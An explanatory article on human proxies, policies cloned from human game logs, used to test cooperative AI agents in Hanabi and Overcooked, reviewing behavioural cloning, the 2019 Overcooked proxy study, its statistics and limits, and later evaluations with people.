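# Human proxies trained on game logs for testing cooperative AI agents

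## What a human proxy is and why cooperative agents are tested with one

A human proxy is a policy that researchers fit to records of human play and use in place of a human partner when they test an AI agent. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The records, called game logs, store every state or observation in a game together with the action the player took. A cooperative agent shares one score with its partner, and its designers want it to do well with people it has never met. Testing with real people is slow and expensive, and the people differ from one test to the next. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxies for the card game Hanabi for this reason in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Most such tests use Hanabi or a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Some of the methods for modelling human players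 come from work on chess, although chess has no shared score.

### Why a self-play score is weak evidence

The easiest partner to provide for an agent is a copy of itself. In self-play training, one learning process controls all the players and improves them together. The self-play score is what the finished policy gets when copies of it control every player. Self-play produced agents that beat human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft without having played with a human in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small payoff trees to argue that this success depended on the games being competitive.

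In each tree the agent moves left or right, and then a person moves left or right. The competitive tree is zero-sum, so the person wants the agent's payoff to be as small as possible. The agent plans for the worst reply and goes right, which guarantees it at least 3. If the person blunders, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree both players receive the same payoff. The best outcome, 8, is on the left, so the agent goes left and counts on the person to make the move that leads there. If the person blunders, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

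This difference holds generally. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the other player replies with $b$. The competitive agent picks the $a$ with the largest $\min_b u(a,b)$, and no reply can push its payoff below that value. The cooperative agent, if it assumes a perfect partner, picks the $a$ with the largest $\max_b u(a,b)$. That value is the highest payoff it can get, and nothing in the calculation limits how much lower its payoff could be with a real partner.

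If the person errs with probability $p$, going left in the cooperative tree has an expected value of $8(1-p) + 1 \cdot p = 8 - 7p$. Suppose, for illustration, that going right yielded 5 whatever the person did. Then left is better only while $p$ is below 3/7. An agent that has only played with itself has had no way to learn $p$, because it depends on how people play, but game logs contain evidence about it.

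Cooperation can also fail when neither agent makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together, known as self-play, settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. Each training run settles on one of those nine at random, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine. Their average score together, called the cross-play score, is therefore 0.11. Strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play training never selects it.

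### Overcooked and Hanabi

In the Overcooked environment that Carroll and colleagues built, two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook has six actions: a step in each of four directions, standing still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on what the cook is facing. The usual score is the team's total over 400 timesteps.

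The five kitchens are difficult in different ways. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to a different part of the job, and the pair does best if each does the nearer part. Coordination Ring is a loop that the cooks have to move around without blocking each other. Forced Coordination puts them in separate areas, where neither can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient but less obvious plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of walking the long way around it.

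Hanabi is less a matter of movement than of meaning. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI and set out the rules. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards: in every colour three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each (four in games of four or five) and see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards or plays:

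- A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. It costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- A discard removes a card from the game and wins back a token. The player draws a replacement.
- A play puts a card on its stack if it is the next one needed. If it is not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack wins back a token.

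The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. A team that loses all its lives scores zero under the published rules, but in much research it keeps the points it had, so averages under the two systems are not comparable.

Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints that a team can give in a game, too few to establish both the colour and the rank of every card it needs to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. A player who is told "this card is red" before the red stack has been started will usually infer that the card is the red 1, because there would be little other reason to mention it. A shared rule like this, which gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, is a convention. In a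 more elaborate convention, the finesse, one player hints at a card that is not yet playable. A second player, who can see that card, concludes that the missing card must be in their own hand and plays it, so one hint gets two cards played. Many players on hanab.live learn a written set of rules called the H-group conventions.

Self-play agents also invent arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues trained a set of agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

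They also tested a self-play agent with people. The agent averaged 23.99 when paired with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random seed used in training. With 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, it averaged 9.15, and the team lost all its lives in 85% of games. That average lets teams keep their points after losing all their lives, so it would be far lower under the official rules. Twenty games is a small sample, but with a standard error of 1.18 it is enough to establish a drop of this size. The result shows that an agent can score well with agents from other training runs and still score poorly with people.

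### The agents under test

The agents tested with human proxies are trained in a few ways. The baseline is plain self-play. Another method is to train a best response to a clone of human players. Researchers fit a policy to game logs, treat this partner as part of the game environment, and train the agent to score as highly as it can with it.

Other methods use no human data. For Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), researchers train many self-play agents separately, save copies from several stages of their training, and then train one new agent to play well with the whole collection. In Other-Play, an agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the copy sees the game with its interchangeable elements randomly relabelled. In Hanabi these elements are the colours, so a private code such as "blue means play your first card" stops working. In the test at the board game club, Hu and colleagues' Other-Play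 agent averaged 15.75.

Off-belief learning (OBL) limits how much hidden meaning an agent reads into past actions by having it interpret them as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that when first-level agents play a card, they know both its colour and its rank unusually often. Each further level picks up the habits of the level below, and conventions gradually form.

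### The choice of partner

Real people are the partners that matter, and testing an agent with them avoids the question of whether the test partner resembles a human. However, Bard and colleagues point out that players take work to recruit and may tire before they have produced enough data. They also saw that people in online game rooms often quit once a perfect score was out of reach, which biases any average over the finished games. People playing at a table also pick up unintended cues from eye movements and hesitations.

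Their own proposal was to test the agent with a pool of artificial partners it has never encountered, some hand-written and some from self-play, with at least 1,000 trials for each. Before every trial, the agent would watch ten games its new teammates had played among themselves. Such a pool takes few resources to run and can contain very different styles. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) object in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that diverse, unseen partners are not necessarily representative of those an agent will actually meet. The objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to cross-play between agents trained from different seeds, which Hu and colleagues offered only as a "cheap proxy" for play with people. An agent that fails in cross-play will probably fail with strangers, but passing does not guarantee that it will succeed with them, as the board game club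 showed.

A third option is to write the partner by hand. A bot called FireFlower follows human-style Hanabi conventions and looks ahead to its partner's likely reply. Anyone can read its rules, which is an advantage over a neural network, but they are one programmer's account of how people play. A bot can also play very well without playing like a person. One of the strongest bots in Bard and colleagues' comparison uses modular arithmetic to encode information about every partner's cards in each hint, which takes more bookkeeping than a human player could manage. Hand-written bots can also be fragile. SmartBot is designed to play with copies of itself, and with other partners its deductions can rule out every possible value for one of its cards.

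A human proxy fitted to game logs is as easy to run as any other bot, but its behaviour is based on how people played. Whether it behaves like those people in a test depends first on how well it was fitted.

### Behavioural cloning

The standard method is behavioural cloning (BC), which treats imitation as a classification problem. The log supplies $N$ pairs of a situation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the recorded player took in it. The clone is a neural network $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, and training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss

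$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

An action adds nothing to the sum if the clone gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the clone gave it probability 1/2, and 4.6 if the clone gave it probability 1/100, so training penalizes confident errors most. In Hanabi, the situation $s_t$ is usually the whole history of what the player has seen and done, since the meaning of a hint depends on what came before. The same loss, computed on games that the clone did not train on, tests how well it predicts actions.

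Minimizing the loss trains the clone to choose each action as often as the logged players did in the same situation, rather than to play well or to copy any particular person. If 70% of them turned left and 30% turned right, the loss is smallest when the clone turns left with probability 0.7.

A game log covers only situations that people reached. Once a clone trained on the log does something slightly odd, it is in a situation with fewer examples, where it is more likely to do something odder. In the worst case, the clone has a probability $\varepsilon$ on each step of making a move no person would make, and after the first such move it plays uselessly until the end. If the first such move comes at step $t$ of a game of $T$ steps, it wastes the remaining $T-t$ steps, so the expected waste is up to about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ steps. A clone that recovered at once would waste only $\varepsilon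 T$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $T$ is 400, the length of an Overcooked test, the clone that never recovers wastes up to about 80 steps on average, while the one that recovers at once wastes 0.4.

Real clones fall somewhere between, and some play badly. The Overcooked clones of Carroll and colleagues kept walking into each other until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. The three-player Hanabi clones of Dizdarević and colleagues scored zero in 70.92% of the games they played among themselves, while the people whose games they were trained on averaged 22.94 points. A clone can fail in these ways and still have low loss on recorded moves, because people, not clones, chose the moves that led to the recorded situations.

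The agent being tested may also play in ways that no partner in the logs did, and so lead even an accurate clone into unfamiliar positions. The clone's behaviour in those positions is based less on human data the more the agent's play differs from that of the logged partners.

### What a proxy test estimates

Let $J(\pi, h)$ be the average score of agent $\pi$ with partner $h$, over shuffles of the deck, seats and other luck. If $P$ is the population of people the agent is meant to play with, a test should estimate

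$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\big[J(\pi, h)\big],$$

the expected score with a person drawn from that population. The self-play score is $J(\pi,\pi)$, and the cross-play score averages $J(\pi,\pi')$ over separately trained partners $\pi'$. A test with a proxy $\hat h$ estimates $J(\pi, \hat h)$.

More games make that estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to $V(\pi)$. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 5 points, 1,000 games estimate $J(\pi,\hat h)$ with a standard error of 0.16. Part of the difference between $J(\pi,\hat h)$ and $V(\pi)$ comes from cloning errors, and part comes from the logs, which may record a different population from the one of interest. Regular players on hanab.live, for example, share conventions that the members of a board game club may never have heard of. The difference also arises because people learn as they play, while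 a fixed proxy does not. Carroll and colleagues suspected that their human participants had worked out the habits of the self-play agents and adjusted to them, and that this was why the agents trained with human data had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy.

The difference matters when the test is used to decide whether an agent is good enough to release, because that decision requires an accurate score. Choosing between two agents requires only ranking agreement, meaning that the agents come out in the same order with the proxy as with people. A proxy that took 3 points off every agent's score would still work for this purpose.

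Test partners meant to resemble the same community of players can still give very different results about which agent is the better teammate, though. Chirra and colleagues compared Hanabi policies that the language model Claude Fable 5.1 had written as code with agents from off-belief learning. With the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, the two were almost level, at 19.34 points for the written policies and 19.70 for the off-belief learning agents. With the Will-Hanabi bot, a hand-written program that follows H-group conventions, the written policies scored 14.87 and the off-belief learning agents 5.19.

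An agent's scores can also vary across partners. An agent that scores 15 with every partner has the same average as one that scores 24 with half its partners and 6 with the rest, but few people would call them equally good. Testing with a single proxy cannot reliably tell them apart, and training one clone on many players' pooled games can also distort the average.

Suppose that half of all people always follow convention A, the other half always follow B, and the team earns a point on each of ten turns if the agent's convention matches its partner's. An agent that always plays A scores 10 with half of people and 0 with the rest, for an average of 5. An agent that guesses on the first turn and then copies its partner averages 9.5. If the human partners are replaced by a clone that looks only at the current turn, both agents average 5, because the clone has correctly learned that A and B are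 equally common but picks between them at random on every turn. That average is right for the first agent but 4.5 points too low for the second. The test also no longer shows that the second agent is better, or that the first agent's score depends on which partner it has.

A clone that uses the game's history can do better, since it would learn from the logs that a player who opened with A carries on with A. The Hanabi proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues have this kind of memory, while the 2019 Overcooked clones received only the current state of the kitchen as input.

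## The first Overcooked proxy, fitted to about sixteen games per kitchen

The practice of testing cooperative agents with a human model they had not trained with began with those Overcooked clones. Carroll and colleagues fitted two clones for each of their five kitchens, trained an agent to play with one, and tested it with the other. They also tested the same kinds of agent with 60 people, which gave a first comparison between a proxy and the players it stood in for.

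### The games and the filter

The logged players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They played in pairs through a web page, and a full game ran for about 1,200 timesteps, three times the length of a test. The researchers removed games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone.

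| Kitchen | Minimum score | Games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 |

A pair in Cramped Room had to serve 11 soups to stay in the data. The single-player standard cannot apply literally to Forced Coordination, where a player alone cannot serve any soup, so its threshold of 160 must come from a looser judgement.

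Some filter was probably necessary. A few people who sign up for online tasks make no effort, and a clone fitted to their games would learn to do nothing. But the filter also removed some of the variety in real play. When two people score less together than one could alone, they are often getting in each other's way. A clone could have learned from their games what people do when a partner is no help. An agent with rigid habits repeatedly puts its partner in that position. The filter also works on pairs, so it removes capable players who had hopeless partners. Carroll and colleagues report how many games they kept but not how many they removed, so the size of this loss is unknown.

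The players went through the five kitchens in a fixed order. A NeurIPS reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper pointed out that people may have been learning the game as they went. If so, the clones for the later kitchens imitate more practised players than the earlier ones do, and comparisons between kitchens partly reflect differences in experience.

Even without a filter, sixteen games would miss much of the variety among players, and each clone got only half of the games. If one pair in twenty plays in some distinctive way, the chance that no such pair turns up in eight games is $0.95^8$, or about two in three. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a 2026 paper, still used the same set of games, fitting each test clone to five of them, and to only three in Forced Coordination.

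### Two clones from one set of games

For each kitchen, the researchers randomly split the games into two groups and fitted a clone to each. They named the first clone BC, after the method, and let agents train with it. The second, H_Proxy, stood in for the real human in the test. The researchers split the games before separating the two players' records, so both records from a game always went to the same clone.

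The split is meant to stop an agent from doing well in tests by exploiting one clone's quirks. If BC tended to stall in a certain corner, an agent trained with BC could learn to work around that, and its score in a test with BC would overstate how well it plays with people. When the agent is tested with H_Proxy instead, what it learned about that corner helps only if H_Proxy stalls there too.

That could easily happen, however, because the two clones had the same network design, inputs and pool of players, and an error that came from any of these would probably appear in both. Carroll and colleagues thought BC was very likely closer to H_Proxy than to a real person. A held-out clone is therefore a fair test of overfitting to one set of games, but a weak test of overfitting to clones in general.

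Each clone was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The agents that learned by trial and error received the complete state of the kitchen as a stack of 20 grids. The clones had far less data to learn from, so the researchers reduced the state to 64 hand-chosen numbers for them. Most of these give the positions, relative to the player, of the partner, the dispensers, the serving counter, the nearest onion, dish and soup, and the nearest pot at each stage from empty to ready. The others cover the player's own position and orientation and whether an empty counter is beside them. Relative positions help a clone generalise, because "the pot is two squares to the left" can mean the same thing in several parts of the kitchen.

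The choice of inputs also limits which human habits a clone can learn. The nearest onion is the only one included in the inputs, so a counter with one onion can produce the same inputs as a counter with three. That may be a handicap in Counter Circuit, where good pairs pass onions across a counter. *Optimal Behavior Prior*, a 2022 paper, is a later attempt to get useful human models from little data.

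The researchers had also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to produce play that a second network cannot distinguish from the recorded play. In early experiments, the resulting models did worse than the behavioural clones.

Two further steps moved H_Proxy away from a plain fit to the games. One was a rule for stuck clones, which took a random action after three or more timesteps in the same position. Carroll and colleagues saw no significant side effects. But a person may sensibly stand at the pot for much of the time a soup takes to cook, while a clone under this rule would start taking random actions after three timesteps.

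The researchers also fitted each clone five times, then picked one BC and one H_Proxy per kitchen by hand so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher. They reasoned that a clone usually plays worse than the person it imitates, so the model standing in for the person should be the better player. This makes the pair more realistic in one respect, but it selects the test partner by its score rather than by how closely it resembles people, which is what matters in a proxy.

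Before testing any agents with the clones, the researchers paired the clones with copies of themselves. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones scored about as well as an average human. They scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which was an early warning about the proxies for those two kitchens.

### Scores with H_Proxy

The agents without human data came from self-play and from population-based training. In the latter, three identically designed agents train with one another, and the training program periodically replaces the weakest with a copy of the strongest that has slightly altered settings. Their main rival was an agent trained as a best response to BC. When this agent trained with a competent clone from the start, it tended to let the clone do the cooking and never learned to play well itself. In every kitchen except Forced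 Coordination, the researchers therefore began its training with self-play and gradually switched its partner to BC.

They also tested BC itself as an agent, and they trained a "gold standard" agent as a best response to H_Proxy. The gold standard has an unfair advantage, since it trains with the very partner it meets in the test. Its score is an estimate of the most that any agent could achieve with that partner, and it helps to explain why the self-play agent loses points. Write $S$ for the self-play agent, $B$ for the best response to BC, $G$ for the gold standard and $H$ for H_Proxy. The drop in the self-play agent's score when H_Proxy replaces its copy is then

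$$J(S,S)-J(S,H) = \big[J(S,S)-J(G,H)\big] + \big[J(G,H)-J(B,H)\big] + \big[J(B,H)-J(S,H)\big].$$

The first bracket is the part of the drop that remains even for an agent trained with H_Proxy, mostly because H_Proxy cooks more slowly than a trained agent. The second is the loss from training with BC instead of H_Proxy. The third is the self-play agent's loss from learning nothing about people.

The second and third brackets were not close to zero, so H_Proxy's weak play was not the whole explanation. The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well when paired with themselves, but with H_Proxy they struggled to match even BC, which only imitates human play. The best response to BC beat both kinds of agent and came closer to the gold standard, so H_Proxy was capable of better teamwork than the self-play agents achieved with it.

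BC and H_Proxy were trained on random halves of the same games, so the distance between $B$ and $G$ in the second bracket partly reflects how much a clone depends on which eight or so games it gets. The published error bars don't include this variation, because they come from repeating the agents' training five times with one fixed H_Proxy per kitchen. Using a different half of the games, or another of the five fits, would have produced a different partner.

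A second experiment used planning instead of learning, in two kitchens where the computation was feasible. One planner computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. It scored very well when paired with itself and far worse with H_Proxy, apparently because it assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible. A planner that used H_Proxy as its model of the partner did much better.

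A planner that used BC as its model sometimes did very badly when paired with H_Proxy. The researchers had made every player in this experiment deterministic to keep the search manageable, and the pair would get stuck in a loop until the end of the game. The result is partly an artefact of the deterministic players, but it also shows that BC and H_Proxy, though similar clones of human players, were not interchangeable.

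### Scores with 60 people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent, which was trained by self-play, by population-based training, or as the best response to BC. The best response to BC scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases it also did significantly better with a human partner than two humans did together.

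An analysis of variance comparing the kinds of agent gave $F(2,224)=6.49$. The $F$ statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and it tends to be near 1 when the groups do not really differ. If they did not differ, the probability of getting a value of at least 6.49 by chance would be about 0.002. In pairwise comparisons, the best response to BC was significantly better than the self-play agents ($p=.01$) and the population-trained agents ($p<.01$).

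The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The 224 degrees of freedom imply that the test treated each game as a separate observation, but each person played several games with the same kind of agent, and a good player is likely to do well in all of them. A test that treated each person as one observation would have had at most 57 degrees of freedom. A NeurIPS reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper also noticed that the error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens.

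The researchers filtered these games too. They removed 41, about one in seven of the 300 that 60 people playing five kitchens each would produce. In some the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in others the person seemed more interested in provoking the agent than in cooking. The participants knew they were playing with an AI, and the researchers suspected that some wanted to find out where it would fail.

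With the uncooperative games put back, $F(2,250)$ was 4.10. The paper reports $p<.01$, but an $F$ of that size gives a $p$ of about 0.018. The advantage over population training remained significant, while the advantage over self-play fell just short ($p=.06$). Leaving out people who are not trying is reasonable when measuring how well an agent cooperates. But the researchers had also removed poor games from the data behind H_Proxy, so the agreement between proxy and people holds for two groups that both exclude the most awkward players.

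The best response to BC outperformed the other agents both with H_Proxy and with people, though by a smaller margin with people. This is an encouraging sign that rankings with H_Proxy match rankings with people, but it covers only three kinds of agent. The agents also differed slightly between the two tests, because the researchers found better training settings after the user study and updated the simulation results without rerunning the study. This change may explain some of the difference between the two margins.

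### People who adapt and a clone that cannot

Carroll and colleagues suggested two other reasons for the smaller margin. The first was that people had adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup to the counter by the same route, even with a person standing in the way. A person who has been blocked once or twice can see where the agent is going and step aside, but H_Proxy has no means of learning to do so. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually kept to one direction around the loop and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

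Since H_Proxy has no memory, an agent's action at step 50 can affect H_Proxy's choice at step 300 only if it left some trace in the kitchen, such as an onion on a counter. The people in the logs presumably learned about their partners over 1,200 timesteps. But H_Proxy cannot distinguish early steps from late ones, so it blends how people played when they had just met with how they played after they got used to working together.

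Let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the points a person gains by adapting to agent $\pi$. A fixed clone leaves this gain out, so even if it is accurate in every other way, it gets the difference between agents $B$ and $S$ wrong by $\Delta(S)-\Delta(B)$. Suppose that $B$ scores 140 with the clone and $S$ scores 100. If people gain 10 points by adapting to $B$ and 30 by adapting to $S$, the scores become 150 and 130, so $B$ still leads, but by less. If they gain 60 by adapting to $S$, it scores 160 and comes out ahead. The researchers guessed, in effect, that $\Delta$ was larger for the self-play agents, whose habits were odd but regular, than for the best response to BC, which already fitted itself to its partner. They did not measure this. One way to check would be to see whether people's scores rose faster over the course of a game with self-play agents than with the best response.

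An agent trained alongside BC also cannot learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because its partner never changes. The researchers proposed giving the human model a memory so it could imitate the learning recorded in the logs. However, people in those logs were adapting to other people, and they may adapt differently to a machine that never gives way. Another proposal was to keep collecting games between people and the current agent and refit the clone to them. This addresses the problem more directly but requires new games with people every time the agent changes.

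The second reason was the quality of the clones. An agent trained with a poor model of people learns to expect the wrong behavior from its partner. The best response to BC had no clear advantage with people in two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the same two where the clones had scored poorly when paired with copies of themselves.

The researchers also tested action prediction on the games from the user study. This is a stricter test than prediction on the original logs, since the agents had led people into situations that two humans might not reach. BC and H_Proxy predicted people's actions fairly well, while the self-play and population-trained agents predicted them poorly. To avoid numerical problems, the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 for the person's actual move as 0.001, which caps the loss on a single move at 6.9. This helped the self-play and population-trained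 agents most, because they were most often confident in the wrong move, so the comparison if anything understates how poorly they predicted.

### Whether any noisy partner would have done

BC is more random than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters many more situations. It may become a better partner simply because fewer situations are new to it, in which case the human data contributed only noise. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility and gave two reasons to doubt it. First, population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but it failed in the same way as self-play. Second, planners can cope with any situation because they calculate a new plan at every step, but they also did badly with H_Proxy unless they had the right model of it.

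The argument from population training is not very strong, because three agents with the same design may not vary much. The planners are better evidence, because no situation is unfamiliar to a planner, so its losses must come mostly from an inaccurate model of its partner. But those results cover only two kitchens and do not show how much of the learned agents' losses had the same cause. The researchers accepted that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost points.

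*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea in the same five kitchens. They trained ten self-play agents, starting each training game from a state drawn from a shared collection. To build the collection, they let every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state, and repeated this as training went on. This gave the agents only experience of situations that other agents create. They never trained with one another, so they had no chance to agree on conventions.

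Average cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already did almost as well with each other as with themselves. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most of the failure in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states and very little from incompatible conventions. This fits Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. It fits Coordination Ring less well, because the gap there shrank from 118 points to 71.

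These results make the noise explanation more plausible than it was in 2019, but the partners were other AI agents, and people create different situations. Gessler and colleagues saw this when they played with the agents that Carroll's group had put online. In Cramped Room, where separately trained agents work together with almost no trouble, leaving plates on several counters was enough to make an agent stand in a corner or pick up and put down the same onion. Some of the online agents had been trained with a human model, so BC's noise had not covered everything a person might do either.

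Robustness also has a drawback, because an agent that must be ready for a wider range of partners can rely less on what any of them will do. In a discussion under *Human-AI Collaboration*, a blog post by one of the 2019 paper's authors, a reply gives the example of two players who must both say "Heads" or both say "Tails". An agent has a good chance of matching a human partner, but it can do no better than luck with a completely arbitrary one. If this reasoning is right, a clone can help in a way that pure noise cannot, by giving the agent information about which partners to expect.

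Human errors are not purely random. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) examined models that treat a person as an optimal player who makes random mistakes. These models go wrong when a person departs from the best play in consistent ways. A cook who always takes the long way around Coordination Ring is easy to work with after a lap or two, unlike one who picks a direction at random every time. BC captures some of these regularities because it learns which mistakes people tend to make in which situations. But it pools many players and has no memory, so it turns some of the differences between them into random variation that an agent cannot learn to predict.

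To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one agent with a BC partner and another with an equally random partner built without human data, then test both agents with people. A NeurIPS reviewer thanked Carroll and colleagues for adding an experiment that compared their method with a noisily optimal model of the human, but the review does not give the result.

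## Later Overcooked studies that tested agents with both proxies and people

Carroll and colleagues tested only three kinds of agent with both H_Proxy and people, too few to settle whether agents rank the same with a clone fitted to a handful of games as they do with people. Researchers have since tested more agents and recruited more people, but most kept the 2019 games, and some replaced the clones with artificial partners not fitted to human play.

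### New human games and a different kind of test

For an early follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues designed four new kitchens and recorded pairs of Mechanical Turk workers playing in them. After removing games in which a player seemed not to be trying, they had 28 to 31 games per kitchen, about twice as many as in 2019.

Knott and colleagues wanted a group of human models instead of a single clone. Nobody had played enough for them to fit a clone to each person, so they fitted many clones to the same pooled games and varied only the random seed. The differences between the clones therefore don't reflect differences between people. For more variety, they wrote a planning program called a Theory of Mind model. At each step it lists the jobs to be done, picks one and moves towards it. Its settings control how far ahead it plans,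 whether it takes its partner into account, and how often it pauses or makes a mistake. They chose these settings by hand or at random, so these partners are not human proxies in the sense of policies fitted to game logs.

Knott and colleagues compared an agent's standard score with its results on a set of unit tests, an idea they took from software engineering. The standard score was the agent's average reward with 20 unseen partners, ten of them clones trained on held-out games and ten of them planning programs. Each unit test puts the agent in a situation where a person can easily see the right move, and checks whether the agent makes it in time. In one test, the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying a soup to the counter. In another, the partner has stopped moving, and the agent has to notice and take over the work.

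None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The planning program, at its most capable settings, scored 86% on unusual kitchen states and 95% on partner behaviour that an agent can handle without memory. Failures like these barely change an agent's average reward because the situations are rare. If a partner stops playing in one game in fifty and the agent earns nothing in that game, its average drops only from 150 points to 147.

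Some changes to training affected the test results and the average reward differently. Starting training games from positions that people had reached improved the agents' test results. Their average reward stayed level if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with planning programs. Training with a mixture of clones and planning programs raised the average reward but did little to improve test results. Knott and colleagues thought the reward rose because the 20 unseen partners were the same kind of mixture. If so, the average reward partly measured how closely an agent's training partners resembled those 20 partners.

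The unit tests cannot replace a human model either. Knott and colleagues discarded situations in which the right move was ambiguous, for example when fetching a dish and fetching an onion both make sense and the choice depends on the partner. Knowing what people do matters most in those situations. There is also no human ranking to compare the tests with. They had first tried to measure robustness with real players, but people differed so much that only a huge sample would have given a clear result.

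### Clones that stand still

Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, report that 58% of the actions recorded in the 2019 games are "do nothing". They suspect that the timesteps went by too quickly for people to react to each one. The clones fitted to these games learned this pattern and spend most of a game in one spot. This is worst for a clone that always takes its most likely action, because it can never leave a position in which people usually paused.

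Carroll and colleagues used a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. Lou and colleagues, who developed a training method called PECAN in 2023, kept that rule and also deleted "do nothing" from the clone's options, and Mahlau and colleagues did the same. If a clone gives "do nothing" a probability of 0.58, deleting it multiplies the probability of every other action by 1/0.42, or about 2.4. The people in the logs acted on about two timesteps in five, but this clone acts on every timestep, so it never chooses to wait for someone to pass.

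A score "with the human proxy" can therefore refer to different partners, even when the clones were trained on the same games. Mahlau and colleagues also point out that newer versions of the game, unlike older ones, let a cook start a pot before all the ingredients are in, which produces a worthless soup. Their agent scored 37.6% more than PECAN's when paired with a clone whose "do nothing" action had been removed, although people do stand still. They did not test either agent with people.

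### Testing with a clone after training with one

The resemblance between training and test partners that affected Knott and colleagues' average reward is also a problem for human proxies. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that an agent trained with one clone can exploit this resemblance to score well with another, without being a good partner for people. They therefore relied on people to judge the agents that had trained on human data.

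Their method, GAMMA, trains an agent with partners that a generative model produces. One part of the model reads a recorded game and compresses one player's style into a list of 16 numbers, $z$. The other part predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. A new value of $z$ gives a new partner, so the agent can train with a different one in every game. The recorded games can come from people or from AI agents.

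A version called GAMMA-HA, for "human-adaptive", uses both. The researchers fit the model to 100,000 games between AI agents and adjust it with the few human games they have. They then draw each partner from a normal distribution centred on $\bar z$, the average style in the human games:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar z, I).$$

The centre of the distribution depends on the people in the logs, but the identity matrix $I$ fixes the spread at 1 in every direction, regardless of how much those people differed from one another.

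Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The participants played 60-second games with nine kinds of agent in random order. One kitchen was Counter Circuit. The other, Multi-strategy Counter, is a harder variant in which the pair can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient spoils the pot. Besides Fictitious Co-Play, the comparison included two other methods that train an agent with a varied population. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) rewards the population for varied actions, and CoMeDi rewards its members for being hard to combine with one another. The average scores with people were:

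| Agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter | Multi-strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Model of human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population and human games (GAMMA-HA) | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

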